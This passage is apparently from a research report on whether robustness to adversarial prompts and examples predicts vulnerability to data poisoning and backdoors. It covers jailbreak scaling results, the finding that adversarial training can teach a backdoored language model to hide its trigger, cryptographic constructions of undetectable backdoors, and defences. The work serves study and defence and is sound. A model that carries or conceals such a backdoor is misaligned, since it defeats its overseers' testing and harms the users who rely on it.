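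The effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models judged film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and in comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Size made less difference overall among Qwen2.5 models. Larger models were consistently more robust in the one task where models had to refuse harmful requests, but those models had already had safety training.

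Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The amount rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for ready-made jailbreak templates between Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the 20-fold rise has little to do with robustness, because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each GCG step therefore takes roughly 14 times as much computation. Success rates after ten steps, which are easier to interpret, fell from 99% to 73% for GCG but only from 99% to 94% for the templates.

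### Whether the trends agree

| Study | Weakness measured | Change as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Poisoning, fixed number of documents | About the same |
| Bowen and colleagues | Poisoning, fixed number and share | Mostly worse, unclear for the backdoor |
| Hu and colleagues | Poisoning, fixed number and share | Much worse |
| Howe and colleagues | Adversarial prompts | Better on some tasks only |
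| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Adversarial prompts | Better, mainly against GCG |

If anything, the two weaknesses move in opposite directions as models grow. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example. Bowen and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for their poisoning results, and Howe and colleagues saw it in adversarial training, where larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness. Part of that advantage came from the larger models starting out more robust, since it didn't grow during training. Still, a model that learns quickly from a few examples would be easier both for its developer to train against adversarial examples and for an attacker to backdoor.

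The comparison is approximate because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions of success. A trend across sizes could also hide an association among models of the same size, just as differences between groups of architectures can hide the pattern within each group. No study appears to have tested one poisoning attack and one set of adversarial prompts on the same range of model sizes.

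### Adversarial training after a backdoor is in place

For image classifiers, adversarial training can make a backdoor easier or harder to plant, depending on the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied its effect on language models that already contain a backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, their backdoors could survive both ordinary safety training and adversarial training aimed at removing unsafe behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the test prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

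The adversarial training made the model look more robust but left the backdoor in place, which is evidence against using one weakness to predict the other. Niu and colleagues had more success with image classifiers, where the adversarial examples resembled triggered images. The prompts found for a language model may have nothing in common with its trigger, in which case training on them is unlikely to change the model's response to the trigger.

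Later work has tested how backdoors withstand other kinds of training, with varied results. In the largest of Hu and colleagues' agent models, the common trigger's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left others partly or fully working, and rerouted others. None of these experiments repeats the adversarial training, and there appears to be no direct replication of that result.

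### Measuring both weaknesses in the same models

Che and colleagues came closer to testing the association directly. They used eight methods to make a model with 8 billion parameters forget hazardous knowledge, which gave them 64 versions, and added a 65th that other researchers had released. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal values. Versions that were weak against several kinds of tampering also tended to be weak against prompts. Three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks.

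The tampering attacks altered finished models rather than poisoning their training data, and none planted a trigger. Fine-tuning on material related to the forgotten knowledge, the attack most similar to poisoning, also followed a different pattern from the others. The 65 versions are not independent, since 64 are successive snapshots from eight methods applied to the same starting model. The researchers also tested nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of prompt attacks, which they attributed to the small number of models.

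Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, found that prompts that were stronger against a model before harmful fine-tuning also tended to be stronger afterward, though they cautioned that they had few data points. Because this association is across prompts, it doesn't show whether the models most vulnerable to jailbreaks are also the easiest to poison.

### Variation between training runs

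A model's average vulnerability to jailbreaks is fairly easy to estimate. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted it for 79 models by comparing each model's answers to a few prompts with those of models they had already tested. With about 98% fewer prompts than a full evaluation, they identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of up to 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

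Vulnerability to a particular prompt is much less stable. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models with a billion parameters each, from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two rounds of the same safety training per run. They gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampled 20 answers to each, and correlated the models' failure rates prompt by prompt, after correcting for sampling noise.

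| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, different run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data had almost as large an effect on which prompts worked as using different data. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the safety training was repeated.

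Average vulnerability varied much less. A single model's average typically lay 3.4 percentage points from the long-run average for its dataset, but the datasets differed by about as much, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time.

This variation makes it harder to measure how poisoning the pretraining data changes a model's response to adversarial prompts. The clean and poisoned models must come from separate runs, so many prompts will work on only one of them even if the poison has no effect. Using the same random seed hardly helps. Three runs from one seed correlated at only 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in the hardware's calculations build up during training. Poisoning the fine-tuning data instead allows a much cleaner comparison, because both models can start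 from the same pretrained model.

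## Backdoors that robustness tests cannot reveal

Researchers can train more models to average out the differences between training runs that make both vulnerabilities hard to measure. But a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that more testing doesn't reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can look robust to every efficient test even though the holder of a secret key can make it misclassify any input.

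### What "undetectable" means

Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company could sell applicants a service that alters a few details of their applications, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

The company needs two algorithms. One trains a classifier h̃ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets a different answer:

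‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from a classifier h that honest training would have produced. A test A answers yes or no, and the requirement is that

| Pr[A(h) = yes] − Pr[A(h̃) = yes] |

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

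The definition has two versions. Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box undetectability also covers testers who can see every weight, the access an owner needs to run PGD.

### A digital signature as a trigger

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently forge a valid signature, even after seeing many genuine ones. Goldwasser and colleagues build the check into the classifier. They treat each input as three parts, a message w, a requested answer y and a possible signature σ:

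h̃(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

For example, an attacker could store a 512-bit signature and four bits naming a class in the lowest bits of 516 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. No value would change by more than 1/255, well within the usual budget of 8/255. Every image would then have an adversarial example for every wrong class, so the true adversarial risk would be 100%. Each image needs its own signature, so someone who saw many triggered images still couldn't make a new one, whereas anyone can copy a white-square trigger.

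A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which h̃ and h differ. This is true even with access to the weights, though a tester who has them might notice the signature check itself. The construction is therefore undetectable only in the black-box sense, but it works for any classifier. It requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is a very weak assumption by the standards of cryptography.

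Further training wouldn't necessarily remove this backdoor. Ordinary training images never contain a valid signature, so in most natural implementations the gradient for the signature check is zero and its weights don't change.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who sees the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to simpler networks. These have one hidden layer with random weights that never change, and training adjusts only the final layer. In one type, called random Fourier features, the classifier is

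h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest developer draws each vector gᵢ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one first picks a secret vector k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. For 3.5, adding k to an input shifts the angle inside that cosine by about 7π, which reverses the cosine's sign. Every term changes sign this way, so a sum of 0.8 becomes about −0.8 and the classifier changes its answer.

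Distinguishing these vectors from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently. The developer can use the specified data and training algorithm and tamper only with the random number generator. The backdoor survives even if the final layer's training method guarantees that layer's robustness. But anyone who sees both x and x + k can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

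| Trigger | Who can't detect it | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Testers who can only query the model | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Secret vector, cosine units | Testers who see all the weights | One hidden layer of random features | Lattice problems are hard |
| Secret vector, ReLU units | Testers who see all the weights | One hidden layer of random features | Finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data is hard |

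### From undetectable backdoors to robustness tests

The argument about robustness has four premises:

1. An honest training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples within a budget γ.
2. A dishonest developer can produce a classifier that no efficient test can tell from the honest ones.
3. With the key, the developer can change any input by at most γ and make the classifier get it wrong.
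4. A robustness test is an efficient test.

The backdoored classifier therefore passes the test about as often as one without a backdoor, even though every input has an adversarial example. If the pass rates differed noticeably, the test would detect the backdoor, which the second premise rules out.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute, since it covers any test that is practical to run on a large model. The first is much less realistic, because even adversarially trained networks have many adversarial examples. However, a weaker conclusion doesn't need the first premise. If PGD succeeds on 50% of images against networks without a backdoor, it must also succeed on about 50% against backdoored ones, even though the key holder succeeds on every image.

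Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for the cosine networks than the key provides. Cosine networks without a backdoor must be about as easy to attack, because otherwise the attack would reveal the backdoor. The cosine networks therefore show that a backdoor can be hidden from someone who sees the weights, but they are a poor example of a model that looks robust.

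Containment still holds for all these backdoors, provided the adversarial budget covers the trigger. But as with jailbreak tests, measured adversarial risk is only a lower bound on the true risk, so it is not an upper bound on backdoor risk.

### Deep networks and invariance-based examples

Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors stay hidden because the tester's computing power is limited. Bogdanov and colleagues planted backdoors that are statistically undetectable, meaning that even a tester with unlimited computing power and all the weights has little chance of noticing them. They measure detectability by total variation distance, the largest difference any test can achieve between its alarm rates on backdoored and honest models. If the distance is 0.05, a test that raises a false alarm on 10% of honest models can catch at most 15% of backdoored ones.

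The backdoor produces a different kind of adversarial example. An invariance-based adversarial example is not a small change that alters the output but a pair of distinct, possibly very different, inputs whose outputs are unusually close:

x ≠ x′ and ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ ≤ δ

Here M is the model, and a smaller δ makes a stronger example. In the linear score w·x + v·z, for instance, changing z from 0 to 3 leaves the score the same when v is 0. Anyone who reads the weights can see that this model ignores z, whereas Bogdanov and colleagues hide the ignored direction.

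Their networks begin with a fixed layer of random weights that compresses n input values into m. The developer picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s and chooses each row of weights so that the pattern almost cancels out. For example, if the pattern is (1, −1, 1, 1) and a row is (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 1.0), adding the pattern to an image changes that row's output by 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 + 1.0 = 0. The later layers receive almost the same numbers with or without the pattern.

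The proof places two further restrictions on the network. Inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are. If inputs could be any decimals, anyone could use linear algebra to find a change to the input that doesn't affect a compressing layer's output, but finding such a change made of small whole numbers is as hard as standard lattice problems. The later layers must also be bi-Lipschitz, which means they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so that they don't create easy collisions of their own.

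Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance is √(m/n). The key holder's advantage over an efficient attacker without the key grows roughly as 2^(n/m), with a reduction that depends on the later layers. If a network compresses n = 10,000 values into m = 100, the distance is about 0.1 and the exponential factor is 2¹⁰⁰. A distance of 0.1 isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that comes close to the limit this distance sets on any test. It sums the squares of the first-layer weights. The sum tends to be slightly too small in a backdoored network because the weights have almost no component along the secret pattern.

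They also built a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, compressing 784 pixels to 256 values. At that size √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the theorem gives only a weak guarantee, and they haven't calculated the actual distance. The network produces embeddings, lists of numbers that represent images, which a separate linear classifier sorted with about 89% accuracy. The network couldn't sort the images into ten classes itself, because a final layer with only ten outputs would compress its input and break the bi-Lipschitz condition.

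An ordinary robustness test would miss this backdoor regardless of the cryptography, because PGD looks for changes that alter the model's answer and the secret pattern leaves it the same. The backdoor is also less powerful than a usual one, because the key holder can't choose what the model outputs. They can only add the pattern without changing the model's answer, which could help defeat a system meant to notice altered images. Bogdanov and colleagues describe two other constructions from 2026, by Choudhary and colleagues and by Eggen and colleagues, that target more practical image classifiers. Their undetectability is computational or based on experiments, not statistical.

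### Triggers that are also features

Detection also faces an obstacle unrelated to cryptography. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data or the attacker, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to other images then pushed the trained network towards answering "cat". An attacker could plant such pictures, but a dataset could also happen to include many cats in hats. Even with unlimited computing power, a defender couldn't tell which had happened. Untampered data can also produce natural triggers, such as a tennis ball in ImageNet.

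Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's internal values, and others assume that the trigger is small. Another assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, but clean-label attacks can violate this assumption.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as

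s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on images with the feature after training on k such images. To estimate strengths on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of the data. In one dirty-label attack with 1.5% of the images poisoned, accuracy was 86.64% on clean test images and 19.90% on triggered ones. After they removed the 10% of training images with the highest scores and retrained, accuracy on triggered images rose to 85.06%.

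The assumption failed when 5% of the images were poisoned. Half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the dataset solved the problem. But the experimenters could tell that something had gone wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, and a real defender without that knowledge might not notice.

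### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked what a defender can achieve when the trigger is chosen at random. In their game, the attacker first picks a function f and a distribution of inputs. The trigger x\* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a second function f\* that differs from f on x\* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must say which.

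This is easier than inspecting a model in advance, because the defender sees the suspicious input. The random choice of trigger also matters, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look the same, leaving the defender to guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions the attacker can use. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The best achievable probability of winning is

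max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender can win by learning many replacement functions, each from a small random sample labelled by the suspicious function. Most samples contain no input on which f and f\* differ, so most replacements behave like f. The defender takes a majority vote of the replacements on the input in question and raises an alarm if the result disagrees with the suspicious function. In the proof, the probability of error is at most about 15dε. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, this bound is 1.5%. With d = 1 million and the same ε, it exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

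The strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can express any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length, no fast defence exists if one-way functions and strong program obfuscation are possible. Obfuscation here means scrambling a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

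Decision trees show that defending against backdoors can be easier than learning. If inputs are uniformly random, a small tree can respond differently to a rare trigger only by using an unusually long path of yes-or-no questions. The defender can follow the input down the tree and raise an alarm if the path is too long. Nobody has an equally simple check for large neural networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

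A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove its effect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose a program for addition modulo n gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. This works even if the program always gives the wrong answer for x + y, because the method doesn't rely on that answer.

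They apply the same idea to models whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function. To predict the output at x\*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x\* and extrapolates. If the model gives 5 at a distance of 2 and 7 at a distance of 4, the prediction at x\* is 3. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. A backdoor at x\* has no effect unless it also corrupts many ordinary inputs, which an accuracy test would detect. The predictions are less precise, however, because extrapolation multiplies small errors. In the basic method, the multiplier grows in proportion to the number of input values.

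The security proof assumes only one thing about the model, that it is accurate, which the defender can check, but it makes strong assumptions about the task. The correct outputs must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitably structured function, such as a shallow decision tree, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs meets these conditions.

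### Certificates and control of training

Randomised smoothing requires less knowledge of the task. The defender runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and combines the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that for models with a bounded numerical output, smoothing limits how much the output can differ between two nearby inputs, no matter who designed the model. For a classifier, the defender can certify an individual input if most of its noisy copies get the same answer. The certificate covers every change to that input within a certain distance, including changes only a key holder could find.

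This doesn't contradict the argument about robustness tests, because the certificate applies to the smoothed model, not the one the developer delivered. If no efficient test can distinguish the delivered model from honestly trained ones, an efficient method that never wrongly certified a backdoored model would also fail to certify almost all honestly trained models.

The noise also has to be larger than the trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or add error correction so that a signature survives the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that smoothing can also preserve a wrong answer. A dishonest developer can corrupt the model's answers everywhere around a chosen input, so that the smoothed model is stable there but still wrong.

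Another approach is to check the training instead of the model, by having the developer supply a cryptographic proof that training followed the agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those is enough to plant the random-feature backdoors and those of Bogdanov and colleagues. The client could supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself, and it doesn't help a client who also relies on the developer to design the procedure. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with access to the training process could also defeat their obfuscated backdoor, since anyone who saw the original secret key could easily recognise the trigger.

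### How far this is from ordinary poisoning

The cryptographic constructions require a developer who controls the model's design or its random numbers. An attacker who can only add mislabelled images to someone else's training set has no obvious way to build in a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected in 2022 that data poisoning would usually fail to meet their white-box standard, because existing methods could find traces of poisoned examples in a network's internal values.

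The proofs show that a good robustness score does not, in general, rule out a backdoor, but the two vulnerabilities could still be associated in ordinary models. The proofs don't cover susceptibility to poisoning, whether adversarial training raises or lowers it, or whether combining two attacks achieves more than using each alone.

A survey of 1,000 models could find backdoors half as often in the most robust quarter as in the rest without contradicting the proofs. That result could help a buyer whose main worry is contaminated training data. It would be of little use against a developer with the skill and motive to hide a backdoor, who could choose a construction that leaves the robustness score unchanged.

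## How to test whether one vulnerability predicts the other

Proofs about specially built backdoors don't show whether the two vulnerabilities go together in ordinary networks. To find out, researchers would have to train many architectures on both clean and poisoned data, which nobody appears to have done on a large enough scale. They would also have to analyse the results carefully, because the same measurements can lead to a positive or a negative answer depending on which networks they compare.

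### The research questions

1. Among training procedures that produce equally accurate networks, do those with higher adversarial risk also have higher poisoning susceptibility?
2. Does the answer depend on the trigger, the labels of the poisoned images or the kind of perturbation?
3. Does poisoning susceptibility predict adversarial risk?
4. Do the answers hold for attackers who can't see the model's parameters, and for attackers who accept any wrong class?

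The first question requires measuring adversarial risk on networks trained on clean data, because a planted backdoor can change which attacks succeed.

The third question needs a separate test because prediction can work better in one direction than the other, even though a correlation is the same in both. Suppose every network that is hard to poison has low adversarial risk, while networks that are easy to poison vary widely in adversarial risk. Then knowing that a network has low adversarial risk wouldn't be enough to conclude that it is hard to poison. A researcher could test each direction by fitting a prediction rule on some architectures and applying it to others. The rule is useful only if it predicts better than one based on clean accuracy alone.

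For the fourth question, a black-box attack that uses random search would be a more independent check than the one Pang and colleagues used, which follows an estimated gradient, much as PGD does. If the attacker accepts any wrong class, a suitable measure is the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies. This is one minus the share it still classifies correctly, which *BackdoorBench* provides.

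### A factorial design

In a factorial study, every architecture is combined with every training method, trigger and poisoning rate. One possible design for CIFAR-10 is:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 30, including convolutional networks and transformers |
| Training method | Ordinary, L∞ adversarial, spatial adversarial |
| Trigger and labels | Patch or faint whole-image blend, each with clean or dirty labels |
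| Poisoning rate | Three for each trigger, chosen in a pilot study |
| Random seed | Three |
| Test perturbations | L∞, L2, spatial and patch attacks, each at several budgets |

For each seed, every pairing of architecture and training method requires one clean network and 12 poisoned ones. The total is 30 × 3 × 13 × 3 = 3,510 networks. By comparison, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each of their CIFAR-10 experiments. The test perturbations require no further training.

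Varying the trigger is important because most research on defences has not done so enough. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, researchers tested the vast majority only against dirty-label attacks. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small (transformer) |
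|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Blend designed to evade detection (Adap-Blend) | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| *Clean accuracy without a backdoor* | *94.7%* | *93.5%* | *80.6%* |

The transformer is the hardest of the three networks to backdoor with reduced colour depth and the easiest with the evasive blend, while the patch shows no difference between the three. If a study used only one of these attacks, its conclusion about which architecture is most susceptible could depend on which attack it chose. In the warp and colour-depth attacks, the attacker also normally controls training, so a study of poisoning susceptibility should use versions that alter only the data.

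Training methods could vary more finely than the table suggests. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, adds a penalty to the loss:

loss + (κ/2) · ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the input‖²

L2 adversarial training with a small budget has a similar effect, because it adds approximately ε times the length of the same gradient to the loss. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, raising κ lowered both the success of a dirty-label backdoor and clean accuracy. A researcher could train each architecture with several values of κ to see whether susceptibility to backdoors changes steadily as adversarial risk falls. Repeating the test with a clean-label backdoor would show whether the penalty also helps against the kind of attack that adversarial training made more effective in the experiments of Weng and colleagues.

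Comparing four triggers with four kinds of perturbation gives 16 correlations. If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one correlation was significant at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore choose their main comparison before they see the results.

### Poisoning rates that reveal differences

If a backdoor's success rate is 100% in every network, or 0% in every network, it can't correlate with anything. In an experiment in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, the backdoor always succeeded with ordinary training at every poisoning rate from 5% upwards, and succeeded at most 5% of the time with adversarial training. The difference between the training methods is clear, but we can't use such results to rank architectures within either group.

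Granziol's theory helps to explain why high poisoning rates hide differences. In a simplified model, m identical poisoned examples change the score of a triggered input by an amount proportional to

m / (c + m)

where c depends on the amount of training data and the strength of regularisation. Suppose c is 10 for one training procedure and 40 for another. With 2,500 poisoned examples, the effects are 99.6% and 98.4% of the maximum, which are almost impossible to tell apart. With 25 examples they are 71% and 38%. The number needed for half the maximum effect is simply c, so it shows the full fourfold difference. A real study could similarly estimate the poisoning rate at which each network reaches 50% attack success.

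In Tajalli and colleagues' experiments on a ten-class ImageNet subset, the patch, blend and warp backdoors all succeeded at least 97% of the time with 5% of the data poisoned. With 0.3% poisoned, they succeeded 86.7%, 73.5% and 61.0% of the time. But more poison doesn't always help the attacker. An evasive patch attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 92.2% of the time with 0.3% poisoned but only 30.1% with 5%, so researchers should measure success at several poisoning rates.

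The disadvantage of low poisoning rates is that the results depend more on which images the attacker poisons. In *BackdoorBench*, the method of choosing those images mattered at 1% but made little difference at 10%. Researchers can reduce this noise by poisoning the same images for every architecture and repeating the comparison with a new selection for each seed.

The perturbation budget needs the same care, because PGD fools nearly every ordinary network at the usual budget of 8/255. The choice can also affect whether a correlation is positive or negative. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many models' accuracy under attack with their scores on other benchmarks. Measures of how closely the models behaved like humans were often negatively correlated with robustness at the medium and high budgets, and the correlations mostly fell as the budget grew.

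### Matching clean accuracy

More accurate networks may learn everything better, including triggers, so a fair comparison requires networks with similar clean accuracy. Among networks trained with the same method, researchers could adjust the width of each one until the clean accuracies of all the architectures are within, say, two percentage points of each other.

Matching ordinary and adversarially trained networks on accuracy is much harder. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 41 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust networks were 7.92 points less accurate on average, and the smallest gap was 2.18 points. A researcher could stop ordinary training early to remove the gap, but this would also give the network less time to learn the trigger. Granziol found that extending training from 90 to 450 epochs increased backdoor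 success along with training accuracy. It therefore seems better to match accuracy only within each training method and to report the accuracy gap between methods.

### How the same networks can give opposite answers

The invented architectures A and B also show why researchers shouldn't pool all their networks in one analysis. B is less robust and easier to poison than A under either training method, but adversarial training makes both architectures more robust and easier to poison, so pooling would mix two opposite relationships.

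| Architecture and training | Adversarial risk | Poisoning susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 80% | 30% |
| B, ordinary | 95% | 60% |
| A, adversarial | 50% | 70% |
| B, adversarial | 65% | 90% |

Under both training methods, the more robust architecture is harder to poison. But the correlation across all four networks is −0.46, and someone who saw only that number might conclude that robust architectures are easier to poison.

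An engineer choosing between architectures for a given training method needs the correlation within that method. Deciding whether to use adversarial training requires knowing how it changes the two vulnerabilities within each architecture. The pooled correlation mixes differences between architectures with the effect of training, and it would change if the study included more networks of one type.

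### How many architectures the study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% significance level, a study needs approximately

n = 3 + [ 2.8 / artanh(r) ]², where artanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For example, artanh(0.5) is about 0.55, so detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, while detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. These are counts of independent training procedures, not training runs. Three seeds of one architecture count as one model, and 30 slight variants of ResNet would count as far fewer than 30.

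The formula also assumes perfect measurements. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences instead of noise. Random errors in the two measures weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.8 for adversarial risk and 0.5 for poisoning susceptibility. The observed correlation is then 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38, and the number of models needed to detect it rises from about 20 to about 52.

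Averaging over seeds makes the measurements more reliable. Three independent poisoned runs per model would raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.75, so the study would need about 34 models instead of 52. However, it would require 102 training runs instead of 52. If suitable architectures are plentiful, adding more is the better use of computing power, although the researchers must still repeat some runs to estimate the reliability.

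### What would count for and against each claim

Because containment is a theorem, experiments can only test whether adversarial risk is low enough in some networks for the bound to be useful.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Within each training method, architectures with higher adversarial risk are easier to poison, and the pattern predicts results for new architectures | The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is narrow and close to zero |
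| Intervention | Making the same architectures more robust consistently raises, or consistently lowers, their susceptibility | Adversarial risk falls a lot but susceptibility hardly changes |
| Interaction | A joint attack succeeds more often than the two attacks' separate effects on the odds would predict | The joint attack does no better than that prediction |

A non-significant correlation among 20 networks would be weak evidence against an association. If the observed correlation were exactly zero, the study would need about 97 networks for the confidence interval to run from −0.2 to 0.2. The results might also support a narrower claim, such as that adversarial risk predicts susceptibility to faint blends but not to patches. This would be plausible because small perturbations can imitate some faint triggers but not a bright patch.

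### Existing collections of models

No public collection covers the whole study, though several could supply part of it. *BackdoorBench* provides downloadable backdoored models at five poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%, on four datasets. Researchers would only need to add clean networks and measure their adversarial risk. But the collection has just four architectures, and their clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet ranges from 44.94% to 76.98%.

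RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, scores its models with the same demanding set of attacks, but measuring their susceptibility to poisoning would require retraining them on poisoned data. Bunzel counted 186 models on it, including 98 for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The models include no ordinary networks for comparison, and many share the same few architectures.

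TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, produced the closest thing to a factorial collection. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* contains 1,008 classifiers of artificial traffic signs, half of them backdoored. The developers varied the adversarial training method, used budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and applied the adversarial attack to 10% or 30% of training batches. Every model has a clean accuracy above 99%, so the models are largely matched on accuracy. However, the programme held back some models because their backdoors didn't work well enough, so the released ones can't be used to measure how often poisoning fails. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* data include a separate set of unreleased "leftovers", but some of these were held back for poor accuracy or unrelated reasons.

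*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes an experiment that tested clean and backdoored models from a later round with adversarial patches. The team optimised patches of three sizes in two positions, running each attack from five random starts. Success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models, except that some small patches placed on the signs worked unusually well in backdoored ones. Of the patches that had over 80% success and attacked a class with a planted trigger, 73% sent images to the same class as the trigger did. The difference between clean and backdoored models disappeared after the team removed patches that overlapped with a planted backdoor in this way. This suggests that a backdoor adds its own weakness without making a model more vulnerable to patches in general, but the experiment doesn't show which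 models were easy to poison.

Other recent work covers too few networks. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports both PGD accuracy and backdoor success, but for only three architectures, and *NCCR* tests its robustness score on only three networks per dataset. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both adversarial risk and poisoning susceptibility across enough architectures to estimate a correlation.

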